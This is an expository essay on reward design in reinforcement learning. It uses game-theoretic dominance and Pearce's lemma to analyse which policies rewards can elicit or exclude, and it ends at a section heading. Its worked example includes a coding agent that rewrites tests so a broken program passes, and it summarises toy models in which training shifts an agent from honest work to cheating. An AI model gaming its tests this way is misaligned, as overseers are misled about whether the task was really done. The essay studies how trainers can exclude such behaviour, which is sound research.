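# Which Behaviours Reward Can and Cannot Produce: Dominance, Rationalizability and the Limits of Training

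## Trainers, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring what it does. The machine, called the agent, acts, a trainer assigns a number to what the trainer observes, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The number is called the reward signal, or reward. AI companies train language models this way to write working code and carry out long tasks. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, through reward alone. It therefore matters which behaviours Alice can produce by choosing the reward and which she cannot.

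Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, has an exact test for whether any belief about the other players would make an action the sensible choice. A small example shows why the same mathematics applies to training.

### A coding agent with three policies

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix a program that fails its tests. At each step the agent is in one of two states, depending on whether the tests fail or pass. While they fail, it has three actions. It can attempt a repair, which succeeds one time in three. It can rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes them, which always works. It can also ask a human for help, but we assume that no help ever comes, to keep the arithmetic short. Once the tests pass, the agent can only wait.

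A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. We use three policies here: Repair, which keeps attempting repairs until the tests pass; Tamper, which rewrites the tests at the first step; and Ask, which keeps asking forever.

The trainer attaches a reward to each action in each state. The return of a policy is its expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) sets out this convention and the other standard definitions. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 3/4, a reward of 1 counts for 1 now, 0.75 at the next step and about 0.56 at the step after. Discounting keeps the total finite when the process never ends, and it favours policies that earn rewards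 quickly. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return.

The return can also be computed from how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted just as later rewards are. These discounted counts are the policy's visit frequencies, called the occupancy measure in the technical literature, and everything later depends on them. Repair's first attempt counts for 1. A second attempt happens only if the first one fails, which has probability 2/3, and the discount multiplies that by 3/4, so it counts for 1/2. The third counts for 1/4, and the whole series adds up to 2. Every policy's visit frequencies add up to 1 + 3/4 + 9/16 + … = 4, and Repair's other 2 come from waiting after the tests pass.

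| Policy | Attempt repair | Rewrite tests | Ask for help | Wait, tests passing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Tamper | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Ask | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A policy's return is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that column. If the trainer gives 1 for every step on which the tests pass and nothing otherwise, the return is 2 for Repair, 3 for Tamper and 0 for Ask. Tamper has the highest return because the tests pass sooner under it. If the trainer also deducts 2 for rewriting the tests, Tamper's return falls to 1 and Repair's is the highest. If the trainer instead gives 1 for asking and nothing for anything else, Ask has the highest return, at 4.

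In symbols, with ω(s, a) for the frequency of action a in state s and r(s, a) for the reward:

return = Σ ω(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the value of a policy as a sum of this form for rewards that depend only on the state. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the corresponding formula for episodes of fixed length. The policy and the environment determine the frequencies in the sum, and the trainer determines the weights.

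A mixture is a lottery over policies, drawn before play begins. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between Repair and Tamper has frequencies halfway between their rows (1, 0.5, 0 and 2.5), so its return is halfway between their returns under any reward. A single policy can produce the same frequencies. Dividing each frequency by the total for its state gives a policy that, whenever the tests fail, attempts a repair two times in three and rewrites the tests one time in three. *Compositional Planning* uses the same method to turn frequencies back into a policy. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid, on which maximising reward is a linear program, as Milosevic and Scherf (2025) explain in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*. A lemma in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that its corners correspond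 to the policies that never randomise. For the coding agent, the polytope is a triangle with Repair, Tamper and Ask at the corners.

### From beliefs to rewards

In game theory, a belief is an assignment of probabilities to what the other players might do. The expected payoff of an action under a belief is the sum of its payoffs against each possible move by the others, each multiplied by the probability of that move. A best response to a belief is an action that maximises this sum, and a never-best response is an action that is not a best response to any belief. Dean (2017) gives these definitions in the lecture slides *Rationalizability*.

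The table above can also be read as a game. The agent picks a row, an opponent secretly picks one of the four middle columns, and the agent receives the number where they meet. If the agent assigns a probability to each column, its expected payoff from a row is the sum of the row's four numbers, each weighted by its column's probability. This is the formula for the return with probabilities in place of rewards, so a player's belief about an opponent and a trainer's choice of reward both set the weights in a linear payoff.

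Probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1, while rewards can be any numbers, but in this example the difference doesn't matter. Every row has the same total, so adding a constant k to all the rewards adds 4k to every return and doesn't change the ranking. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change it either. Any reward can therefore be converted into a belief with the same best policies. For example, take the reward that gives 1 for passing tests and subtracts 2 for rewriting them. Adding 2 throughout gives weights of 2, 0, 2 and 3, and dividing by 7 makes them probabilities. Repair's expected payoff is then 10/7, Tamper's 9/7 and Ask's 8/7, the same order as before.

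Asking whether a behaviour is optimal under some reward is the same kind of question as asking whether an action is a best response to some belief. The closest published version of this translation is Turner and colleagues' definition of a "non-dominated" pattern of visits, one that is strictly better than every other under at least one reward and discount factor. The translation is useful because Pearce proved that an action is never a best response exactly when some other action, or a mixture of actions, does strictly better whatever the other players do.

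Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently extended the idea. They required each player to believe that the other players also choose best responses to their own beliefs, and so on without end. They called the actions consistent with this requirement rationalizable.

### The constant reward

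If the trainer gives a reward of 5 for every action in every state, every policy is optimal. Repair, Tamper and Ask each earn 5 × 4 = 20, and so does every mixture of them. The counterpart in the game is a player who thinks the four columns are equally likely and so expects exactly 1 from every row. Skalse and Abate call a reward trivial if all policies tie under it. If some policies finish the task early and the rewards then stop, a constant positive reward favours the slower policies, but a reward of zero still makes all policies tie.

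Taken literally, then, the claim "no reward can elicit this policy" is false for every policy. It can be true only if we add a further condition, and theorists have used several.

The obvious stricter test is to require a reward under which the policy beats every policy with different visit frequencies, since a policy that merely ties with everything else has not been singled out. Repair, Tamper and Ask all pass, each under one of the rewards tried earlier. The coin toss between Repair and Tamper fails, because its return is the average of theirs and can't exceed both. Policies with the same visit frequencies are left out of the comparison because they earn the same return. For example, if the agent could also delete the logs once the tests pass, an agent that asks forever would never get that far, so whether it would have deleted them doesn't affect its return. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*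 (2022) discusses a similar pair of policies, which differ only in a state that neither reaches, and treats them as interchangeable because they lead to identical outcomes. Abel and colleagues apply a strict standard to whole sets of policies: a reward realises a set if all its members share the highest return and every other policy earns less. Some sets can't be realised when the reward can depend only on the current state and action, such as the pair "always clockwise" and "always counterclockwise" around a grid.

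A different condition limits which rewards the trainer can use. Suppose the company can see only whether the tests pass, and gives a positive reward w for each step on which they do. The returns are 2w for Repair, 3w for Tamper and 0 for Ask, so no permitted w makes Repair optimal, even in a tie. This is an impossibility result, though a small one, and it depends on w being positive. If zero were also permitted, the three policies could tie again, so a limit on rewards addresses the objection only if it excludes trivial rewards such as zero.

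The last condition concerns whether the agent has anything at stake besides reward. In the model in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), the agent maximises the sum of its own payoff and the reward. Suppose each attempted repair lowers the coding agent's own payoff by 1. Under zero reward, Repair now totals −2 and the other two policies total 0, so zero reward no longer makes every policy optimal. If the trainer can reward only passing tests, at w per test, Repair totals 2w − 2. It matches or beats Ask only if w is at least 1, and Tamper only if w is at most −2, so no w makes Repair optimal. But a trainer who knew about the loss and could reward individual actions would add 1 for each attempted repair, and under that reward all three policies would tie again. The loss therefore restricts the trainer only when the trainer doesn't know about it or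 can't reward the actions that cause it. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer doesn't know the agent's preferences.

### Elicited, excluded, reached

Claims about what training can do differ in strength and are easy to confuse. A policy is weakly elicitable if it is optimal, possibly in a tie, under at least one permitted reward. It is strictly elicitable if, under at least one permitted reward, it beats every policy with different visit frequencies. To exclude a behaviour, the trainer chooses a reward under which no optimal policy shows that behaviour.

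One reward can elicit a policy that another excludes. Rewarding passed tests strictly elicits Tamper, but adding a deduction of 2 for rewriting the tests excludes Tamper and every other policy that ever rewrites a test. If no policy that shows a behaviour is even weakly elicitable, every permitted reward excludes that behaviour, however carelessly the trainer chooses it. This is the strongest guarantee that this kind of analysis can give. Showing only that a policy is not strictly elicitable gives a much weaker guarantee, because such a policy can still tie for optimal. With a deduction of exactly 1 for rewriting the tests, for example, Repair and Tamper both earn 2, so the coin toss between them is also optimal.

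The definition of an optimal policy doesn't determine how a learning algorithm treats such a tie. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* works through a simple case. Each update changes the weight on an action in proportion both to how far its reward exceeds the current average and to how likely the agent is to try it. When two actions are equally good, the likelier one therefore gains more weight, is tried more often, and gains more again. In an idealised process with no sampling noise, its lead over the other grows at every moment.

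Unequal rewards can also give misleading results for a while. In another of Geodesic's models, honest work succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks, while cheating always earns full reward. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the agent learns honest work first, then switches to cheating with enough further training. When updates use small samples, a few lucky draws early on can make it switch sooner. Geodesic offers these models as aids to intuition, not as evidence about language models.

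*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) provides some experimental evidence on whether training reaches the optimum. It reports on models in a game where a key usually works but the agent must sometimes switch to a hammer. On held-out problems, reinforcement learning closed between 74 and 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the starting model and the optimal policy. But when the training text had rarely shown the switch, reinforcement learning did worse than no training. The optimal policy was of the same kind in both cases, but the second group of models seldom succeeded with the hammer, so they had few such successes to learn from.

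Abel and colleagues deliberately leave learning dynamics for later work. Skalse and Abate conclude that a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly, because training in complex environments often fails to find the optimum. If the coding agent receives 1 for passing tests and loses 2 for rewriting them, Repair is the only optimal policy, but Tamper, at 1, still ranks above Ask, at 0. Training would then push an agent that never discovers repairs towards rewriting the tests. A deduction of 4 would lower Tamper to −1 and push that agent towards asking for help instead.

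## When an action is never a best response

A trainer can show that some reward makes a policy optimal by giving one example, but showing that no permitted reward does seems to require checking them all, and there are usually infinitely many. Game theorists have the same difficulty with beliefs. Pearce's lemma resolves it by showing that if an action is never a best response, a single mixture of other actions is enough to prove this for every belief.

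### Three actions against two columns

A player chooses row T, M or B (top, middle or bottom), while an opponent chooses column L or R. The table gives the player's payoffs.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3 | 0 |
| M | m | m |
| B | 0 | 3 |

T gives a payoff of 3 if the opponent chooses L and 0 if the opponent chooses R. B gives the reverse, and M gives m either way. If the player thinks the opponent will choose L with probability p, the expected payoffs are 3p for T, 3(1 − p) for B and m for M. The larger of the first two is always at least 1.5, and it equals 1.5 when p = 1/2.

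If m is 1, M is never a best response, because whatever the player believes about the column, one of the bets has an expected payoff at least half a point higher. Neither bet dominates M on its own, since T gives 0 against R and B gives 0 against L. But tossing a fair coin between T and B gives an expected 1.5 against either column, so this mixture strictly dominates M. So does any mixture that picks T with a probability strictly between 1/3 and 2/3 and B otherwise.

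At m = 1.5, M is a best response only to the belief p = 1/2, where it ties with both bets. At m = 2, it is the only best response whenever p lies between 1/3 and 2/3. For any m between 1.5 and 3, that range runs from 1 − m/3 to m/3.

### The lemma and its proof

In a finite two-player game, an action is never a best response exactly when some mixture strictly dominates it. Battigalli (2025), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, calls this the Wald–Pearce lemma because the statistician Abraham Wald had proved a related result in the 1940s, before Pearce proved the lemma.

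One direction is easy to prove. If a mixture does better than M in every column, it does better on average under every belief. The mixture's expected payoff is an average of the expected payoffs of its actions, so under any given belief at least one of those actions must also beat M, which means M is never a best response.

The argument for the other direction uses a hypothetical contest over whether M is a poor choice. A challenger picks a mixture of T and B, an adversary picks a belief, and the challenger receives the mixture's expected payoff minus M's. Battigalli calls this difference, written here as D(mixture, belief), the incentive to deviate.

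Suppose the adversary must announce the belief first, and the challenger then replies with the best alternative to M under that belief. M is never a best response exactly when this reply earns a positive amount whatever belief the adversary announces. In the example, the adversary does best to announce p = 1/2, which leaves the challenger 1.5 − m.

Now suppose the challenger must announce the mixture first. The adversary then picks the column where that mixture earns the challenger least. Spreading probability over several columns wouldn't help the adversary, since an average is never lower than its lowest term. A mixture strictly dominates M exactly when it earns the challenger a positive amount against every column. A mixture with probability λ on T earns 3λ − m against L and 3(1 − λ) − m against R. The challenger does best with λ = 1/2, again earning 1.5 − m.

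The two amounts agree because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem. In a finite contest of this kind, the order of announcements makes no difference as long as both sides can randomise:

min over beliefs of (max over mixtures of D) = max over mixtures of (min over columns of D).

The left side is positive exactly when M is never a best response, and the right side is positive exactly when a mixture strictly dominates M. The two sides are equal, so each condition implies the other, which proves the lemma. In the example, both sides equal 1.5 − m. When this value is zero, M is a best response only in a tie, and when it is negative, some belief makes M the only best response.

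The challenger must be able to randomise. With m = 1, a challenger who had to announce a single bet in advance would lose 1 against the wrong column, while one who heard the belief first could always gain at least 0.5. A challenger who announces a mixture of bets can guarantee an expected gain of 0.5 without hearing the belief first.

### From beliefs to permitted rewards

The same table can describe training. Let T, M and B be policies that give short, medium and long answers to questions. The company employs two panels of raters. Panel L prefers short answers and panel R prefers long ones, and each column gives the returns when that panel alone sets the reward. If the company gives panel L a weight of p and panel R a weight of 1 − p, the returns to T, M and B are 3p, m and 3(1 − p), as before.

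Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, prove a version of the lemma that covers this case. They replace beliefs with "situations", which can be anything that affects payoffs linearly. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so rewards qualify. Restated for training, their result is:

*If the set of permitted rewards is convex and compact, a policy is optimal under none of them exactly when one mixture of policies earns a strictly higher return under all of them.*

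A set of rewards is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. With finitely many states and actions, it is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. The theorem also requires a finite list of alternatives, for which we can use the policies that never randomise. These policies lie at the corners of the polytope of visit frequencies.

The proof is geometric. With m = 1, each permitted reward can be plotted as a point whose horizontal coordinate is T's lead over M and whose vertical coordinate is B's lead over M. Panel L alone gives the point (2, −1) and panel R alone gives (−1, 2). The weighted rewards fill the segment between them, on which the two coordinates add up to 1. M is optimal where neither lead is positive, which is the lower-left quarter of the plane. The segment never enters that quarter, because the coordinates there add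 up to at most 0.

When a compact convex set and a closed convex set don't meet, a straight line can pass between them. Here one such line is x + y = 1/2. Neither coefficient can be negative, because the lower-left quarter extends forever to the left and downwards and would eventually cross the line. Rescaled to add up to 1, the coefficients are 1/2 and 1/2, which are the probabilities in the dominating mixture. The mixture's lead over M is x/2 + y/2, which equals 1/2 at every point of the segment. With more policies, the plot has more axes and the line becomes a hyperplane, but the argument is the same. Cheng and Börgers take this method from a 1975 paper by Peter Fishburn.

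The trainer doesn't have to examine every permitted reward. If the permitted rewards are all the weighted averages of a finite list r₁, …, rₖ, a policy that leads under each reward on the list leads under all of them. The test is then a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves. Let Rⱼ be the return of the policy under test when the reward is rⱼ. The program searches over achievable visit frequencies ω for the largest ε such that

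Σ ω(s, a) · rⱼ(s, a) ≥ Rⱼ + ε for every j from 1 to k.

If the largest ε is positive, no permitted reward makes the policy optimal, and the solution gives a policy that beats it under every permitted reward. If the largest ε is zero, at least one permitted reward makes the policy optimal.

The set of permitted rewards must be convex for this result to hold. Suppose m = 2 and the company must choose one panel or the other, with no weighting. Medium answers are never optimal, because T earns 3 under panel L and B earns 3 under panel R. But no mixture of T and B beats M under both panels, because the mixture's returns add up to 3 across the panels and M's add up to 4. If the company could weight the panels equally, M would earn 2 and the others 1.5. So when the permitted set is not convex, a dominating mixture still proves that no permitted reward makes a policy optimal, but the absence of one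 doesn't prove that some permitted reward does. Random assignment can restore convexity. If a coin toss decides which panel rates each answer, and the agent can't tell which, the agent in effect faces the equally weighted reward.

Compactness matters less. Cheng and Börgers prove that even without it, if an action is never optimal, some mixture is never worse than that action and is sometimes better. But there may be no mixture that is always strictly better. Their example amounts to two policies with returns y₁ and y₂ and a third that always earns 0. The permitted pairs (y₁, y₂) are those in which neither number exceeds 1 and their sum is positive, plus those in which −1 ≤ y₁ < 0 and y₂ = −y₁. This set is not compact because it lacks part of its boundary. At least one of the two returns is always positive, so the third policy is never optimal. A mixture that favours the first policy earns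 less than 0 near (−1, 1), one that favours the second earns less than 0 near (1, −1), and an even mixture earns exactly 0 on the added pairs. So no mixture is strictly better than the third policy everywhere, although the even mixture is never worse and is sometimes better.

The lemma is useless if the set of rewards includes a trivial one such as zero, even if the set is convex and compact. Removing zero doesn't always help, because if the trainer can use both a reward and its negative, their average is zero, and the set without zero isn't convex. The two panels avoid this problem because their weights must add up to 1.

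### Weak dominance and beliefs that rule nothing out

A fourth policy, W, gives short answers and leaves out their sources. Panel L still gives it 3, but panel R gives it −1. T earns as much as W from panel L and more from panel R, so T weakly dominates W, meaning that it is never worse and is better in at least one case. W is optimal only if panel L has all the weight, and then it ties with T.

In a game, this corresponds to a player who is certain that the opponent will choose L. A second lemma in Pearce's paper covers players who are less sure. An action is a best response to some belief that gives every column a positive probability exactly when no mixture weakly dominates it. Cheng and Börgers extend this to other convex sets of situations in finitely many dimensions, where such beliefs correspond to points away from the set's edge. One direction is easy to prove. A weakly dominating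 mixture does at least as well as the action in every column and better in at least one. If every column has positive probability, the mixture therefore has a higher expected payoff, so the action is not a best response.

Theorists have disagreed about whether to rule out weakly dominated actions. Bernheim discusses a game, suggested by Mark Machina, in which two players each name a positive integer and the lower number wins. Naming 1 weakly dominates every other choice, but a player who is sure that the opponent will name 1,001 loses nothing by naming 1,000. Bernheim finds such certainty implausible, but he doesn't think the choice is strictly irrational. Hammond (1991), in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour*, follows Pearce in studying "cautious" players, who give a positive probability to every choice by the others that they haven't already ruled out.

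A trainer can be deliberately cautious by putting some weight on panel R. Any positive weight, however small, excludes W. But T's lead over W is only 1 − p. With a weight of 0.01 on panel R, the lead is 0.01, and training that stops short of the optimum may not fix the missing sources.

At m = 1.5, no mixture weakly dominates M, but the even mixture of T and B matches it exactly in both columns, so a player could drop M without ever losing by it. Cheng and Börgers call such an action redundant. They prove that when the situations form a convex set and payoffs are linear, an action is the only optimal choice in some situation if and only if it is neither redundant nor weakly dominated. If no two actions are identical, the actions that meet this condition also form the smallest set that always contains an optimal choice.

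Borderline cases are rare if payoffs are arbitrary numbers. A lemma in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) shows that in a single-agent decision with generic payoffs, an action that is weakly dominated by some mixture of the others is also strictly dominated. "Generic" excludes coincidences that a tiny change in the payoffs would destroy, such as m being exactly 1.5. Rewards are often not generic. Two policies that differ only in ways the trainer can't observe tie under every reward the trainer can give, so no small change to those rewards breaks the tie.

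### Two opponents who may think alike

With three or more players, whether the lemma holds depends on which beliefs a player may hold about the others. Suppose the player now faces two opponents, who each choose L or R.

| | Both choose L | Both choose R | They differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A player who is sure the opponents will match, but has no idea on which letter, expects 2 from M and 1.5 from either bet. M is therefore a best response, and no mixture dominates it.

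This belief treats the opponents' choices as correlated. Suppose instead that the player must treat them as independent. Let x be the probability that both choose L and y the probability that both choose R. T's expected payoff exceeds M's by 1 − 3y, and B's exceeds M's by 1 − 3x, so M is a best response only if x and y are both at least 1/3, which would make xy at least 1/9. But if the opponents choose L independently with probabilities q and r, then xy = q(1 − q) · r(1 − r), which is at most 1/16. M is therefore never a best response to independent beliefs, although no mixture dominates it.

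The cause is again a lack of convexity. "Both will surely choose L" and "both will surely choose R" are each independent beliefs, but their average is correlated. Dean therefore allows correlated beliefs when he states the lemma for any number of players. Bernheim doesn't allow them, arguing that players who choose separately can't affect each other, so correlation between their choices would be "nonsensical". With three or more players, his procedure can rule out more actions than dominance does.

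Hammond disagrees. He finds it somewhat implausible for players to think their own choices are correlated with other players' choices, but entirely reasonable for one player to think that two other players' choices are correlated with each other. This seems right for beliefs, because correlation doesn't require one opponent to influence the other. Two people who have never met may have learned the game from the same book, and someone who doesn't know which book it was should expect their choices to match.

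### Infinite menus and plans over time

The lemma can fail when there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose an opponent names a positive integer, and the player may either abstain, for a payoff of 0, or set a limit. The player who sets a limit gains 1 if the integer is within it and loses 1 otherwise. Under any ordinary probability distribution over the integers, some limit gives the player a better than even chance of gaining, so abstaining is never a best response. But no mixture of limits dominates abstaining, because any mixture will probably lose against a large enough integer.

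Zimper (2005), in *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies*, extends the lemma to infinite sets of actions, provided that the sets are compact and payoffs vary continuously with the opponents' choices. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025) gives a similar result for compact sets and continuous payoffs. *Pure strategy dominance with quasiconcave utility functions* shows that a single action, rather than a mixture, is enough to dominate any never-best response if the action sets are compact and convex and payoffs are continuous and quasiconcave in the player's own action. Quasiconcave means that an action between two others never has a lower payoff than the worse of them. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum output length has only finitely many possible outputs, so the finite lemma covers it in principle, though nobody could list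 them all.

When decisions unfold over time, a rational sequence of actions can look dominated to an observer who doesn't see the information behind it. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) gives the example of a chief executive who can invest 1 in a project and then another 1, for a return of 4 if conditions turn out well and nothing if they don't. The executive invests once and then pulls out. That loses 1 in either case, while never investing loses nothing. The sequence can still be rational if the executive had good news before the first payment and bad news after it.

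Their theorem replaces the dominating mixture with a rule for changing course that may depend only on what has happened so far. An observed sequence is irrational under all possible information exactly when some such rule does better along that sequence in every state of the world and never does worse elsewhere. No such rule exists for the executive, because a rule that cancels the investment at the first payment does so whether the executive would later have pulled out or gone on to a profit.

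Ruling out some actions still requires comparing them with mixtures of other actions. In another of their examples, a firm can back one of two technologies now, earning 5 if it is right and 3 if it is wrong, or wait and have its payoff multiplied by δ, a number below 1. Betting now guarantees at least 3, which rules out waiting if δ is below 3/5. Choosing the technology by coin toss guarantees an expected payoff of 4, which rules out waiting if δ is below 4/5. If δ is 4/5 or above, waiting is rational for a firm that starts with even odds and expects to learn which technology is right.

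In training, the lemma therefore applies to policies, which are complete plans, not to individual runs. The coding agent from the previous section gets a reward of 1 for each step on which the tests pass and a deduction of 2 for rewriting the tests. Repair is optimal, with an expected return of 2. But a run in which four repairs fail and the fifth works earns only about 0.95, less than the 1 that Tamper always earns. A trainer who saw only that run might wrongly conclude that the agent had a bad policy.

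### When only a ranking is known

So far the payoffs have been exact numbers. Suppose instead that an observer knows only how the player ranks the outcomes, with 3 best, m in the middle and 0 worst. The choice between M and the bets depends on how close the middle outcome is to the best one, which the ranking doesn't show.

If every payoff is replaced by its square root, an even bet between 3 and 0 is worth about 0.87. With m = 1, M is still worth 1, so it is now the only best response at p = 1/2, although the ranking of payoffs hasn't changed. The threshold for M falls from 1.5 to 0.75. If every payoff is squared instead, the threshold rises to about 2.12. The square root is a concave function, which means it compresses differences between high payoffs more than differences between low ones. Economists use such functions to represent risk aversion. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer prove in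 *The comparative statics of dominance* (2025) that increasing concave transformations never turn an undominated action into a dominated one, even if each column has its own transformation. No other transformations have this property in every finite problem, except degenerate ones that make payoffs constant.

*Pure Strategy Dominance* (Börgers, 1993) covers the case where only the ranking is known. An action passes its test if it is a best response for some belief and some choice of numbers that respects the ranking. It fails exactly when, for every set of columns that the player might consider possible, some single action, rather than a mixture, weakly dominates it on that set. M passes for every m between 0 and 3, because neither bet weakly dominates it when both columns are possible. *Ordinal dominance and risk aversion* (Gafarov and Salcedo, 2014) reports a related result for rationalizability,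 which also requires the other players to be rational. For any ranking, some choice of numbers makes the rationalizable actions exactly those that survive repeated removal of actions dominated by a single other action. *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction* (Guarino, 2023) extends Börgers's approach to games played over several moves, partly so that experimenters can test whether subjects are rational without assuming anything about their attitude to risk.

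This matters when trainers collect comparisons instead of scores. Suppose one group of raters ranks short answers above medium ones and medium ones above long ones, and the other group has the opposite ranking. If the two groups have equal weight, medium answers are optimal when m = 2 and excluded when m = 1, and both values fit every comparison. The rankings alone can exclude only policies that fail Börgers's test. For example, a policy of giving short answers with insults added fails if all raters rank it below plain short answers.

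Companies train on numerical scores, so a person or a method has to set m. A common method fits a score to each answer by assuming that raters agree more often the further apart two answers are in quality. The rate of disagreement determines the gaps between scores. If the assumption is wrong and the method scores medium answers too close to the worst ones, training will exclude a policy that the raters' actual preferences would have made optimal.

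## Policies that no reward can single out

Suppose the company sees everything the agent does and can assign any reward to any action in any state. It can then set every reward to zero, so every policy is weakly elicitable and Pearce's lemma excludes none of them. Only some policies are strictly elicitable, depending on where they lie in the polytope of visit frequencies.

### The polytope and its corners

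An agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* expresses this as one equation for each state s:

Σ ω(s, a) over all actions a = ρ(s) + γ · Σ ω(s′, a′) · T(s′, a′, s) over all states s′ and actions a′.

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and T(s′, a′, s) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. Under Repair, the coding agent always starts in the failing state, which contributes 1. It makes 2 discounted repair attempts, each of which fails with probability 2/3, so with a discount factor of 3/4 the failed attempts contribute 3/4 × 2 × 2/3 = 1. The total is 2, which matches Repair's frequency in that state.

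Any non-negative numbers that satisfy all these equations are the visit frequencies of some policy. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, the polytope has at most |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, according to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), one for each alternative to a default action in each state. The coding agent has two alternatives while the tests fail and none once they pass, so its polytope is a flat triangle.

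The policies at the corners of the polytope are the deterministic ones, which never randomise. A corner is a point that is not an average of two other points in the polytope. A deterministic policy has a frequency of zero for every action it doesn't take. If its frequencies were an average of two other policies' frequencies, both of those policies would need zeros in the same places, because frequencies can't be negative. Both would then take the same actions as the deterministic policy in every state they reached, so all three would have the same frequencies.

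A policy that randomises in a state it reaches is not a corner, because it lies between two policies that differ from it only in that state. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves the same correspondence between corners and deterministic policies for agents that optimise long-run averages instead of discounted totals.

A trainer can single out any corner by giving a reward of 0 to the action its policy takes in each state and −1 to every other action. That policy earns 0. Any policy with different visit frequencies must take some other action in a state it reaches, so it earns less than 0. If the trainer singles out Tamper this way, Tamper earns 0, Repair −2 and Ask −4. Each policy's frequencies add up to 4, so errors of less than 1/4 in the individual rewards change each policy's total by less than 1, and Tamper still earns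 more than Repair.

Every deterministic policy is therefore strictly elicitable. Skalse and Abate use a reward of this form and conclude that the question of what rewards can express is "rather trivial" if a task is just one deterministic policy. But the construction works as well for Tamper as for Repair. If a company can reward anything, no deterministic behaviour is mathematically impossible to elicit, however dangerous, so an impossibility result has to come from limits on the reward. The construction also requires the trainer to already know which action is right in every state.

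### Rock, paper, scissors

Skalse and Abate use rock, paper, scissors to show that no reward can make playing each move with probability 1/3 the only optimal policy. Suppose the trainer gives a fixed reward for each move. The even mixture then earns the average of the three rewards. This average equals the highest reward only if all three are equal, in which case every policy is optimal.

Reward also can't single out a policy that randomises in a state it reaches. The return is linear in the visit frequencies, so its maximum is always attained at a corner of the set of achievable frequencies, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. A random policy can be optimal only if it ties with deterministic ones.

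Objectives that aren't linear can single out a random policy. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) studies goals that are convex functions of the visit frequencies. For example, the trainer could ask the agent to minimise the sum of the squared probabilities of the three moves. This sum is 1 for a fixed move and reaches its minimum, 1/3, for the even mixture. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, one of which adds a term that depends on the agent's probabilities in each state. To use such a term, the trainer has to know those probabilities, not just which move the agent made.

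### Which policies can tie for best

Many tasks accept more than one policy. Skalse and Abate prove which sets of policies can be exactly the optimal ones for some reward. Each state must have a list of at least one approved action, and the set must contain every policy that always chooses from these lists, and no others.

A reward of 0 for every approved action and −1 for the rest makes the optimal policies exactly those that take only approved actions. Every reward produces a set of this kind, because we can count as approved, in each state, the actions that lead to the highest total reward from then on. An optimal policy can switch freely among these actions because they all lead to the same total. A policy counts as optimal here only if it does as well as possible from every state, including states it never reaches.

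A reward therefore can't make some combinations of optimal actions optimal without making them all optimal. With two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies and 15 non-empty sets of them. Each state has three possible lists of optimal actions, so only 3 × 3 = 9 of these sets can be the full set of optimal policies. The six exceptions are the four sets of three policies and the two pairs whose members differ in both states.

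Abel and colleagues use one of those pairs as their main example, in which the task is to take a different action in each state. Suppose the agent alternates between a left room and a right room whatever it does, and chooses action 1 or action 2 each time. The acceptable policies are "1 on the left, 2 on the right" and the reverse. If the agent starts on the left and the discount factor is 0.9, its visit frequency is about 5.26 for the left room and 4.74 for the right. Let a be the extra reward for choosing action 2 over action 1 on the left, and b the same on the right.

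| Action on the left | Action on the right | Return, compared with always taking action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.26a |
| 1 | 2 | 4.74b |
| 2 | 2 | 5.26a + 4.74b |

The returns of the two acceptable policies (the middle rows) have the same sum as those of the other two. So the acceptable policies can't both beat the others, and if they tie for best, all four policies tie. Geometrically, the four policies are the corners of a rectangle, with the acceptable ones diagonally opposite. The return can be highest at one corner, along one edge or everywhere, but not at two opposite corners alone. In an appendix, Abel and colleagues note that changing the discount factor or the effects of the actions doesn't make a suitable reward possible.

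Swapping the names of the actions in one room turns this into a requirement to be consistent. For example, a company may not care whether an agent uses British or American spelling, as long as it uses the same one in both documents it is writing. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats rewards as a notation for preferences. Two rewards mean the same thing if they rank policies the same way, and Abel and colleagues' result shows that some preferences can't be written in this notation.

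### A test for any list of policies

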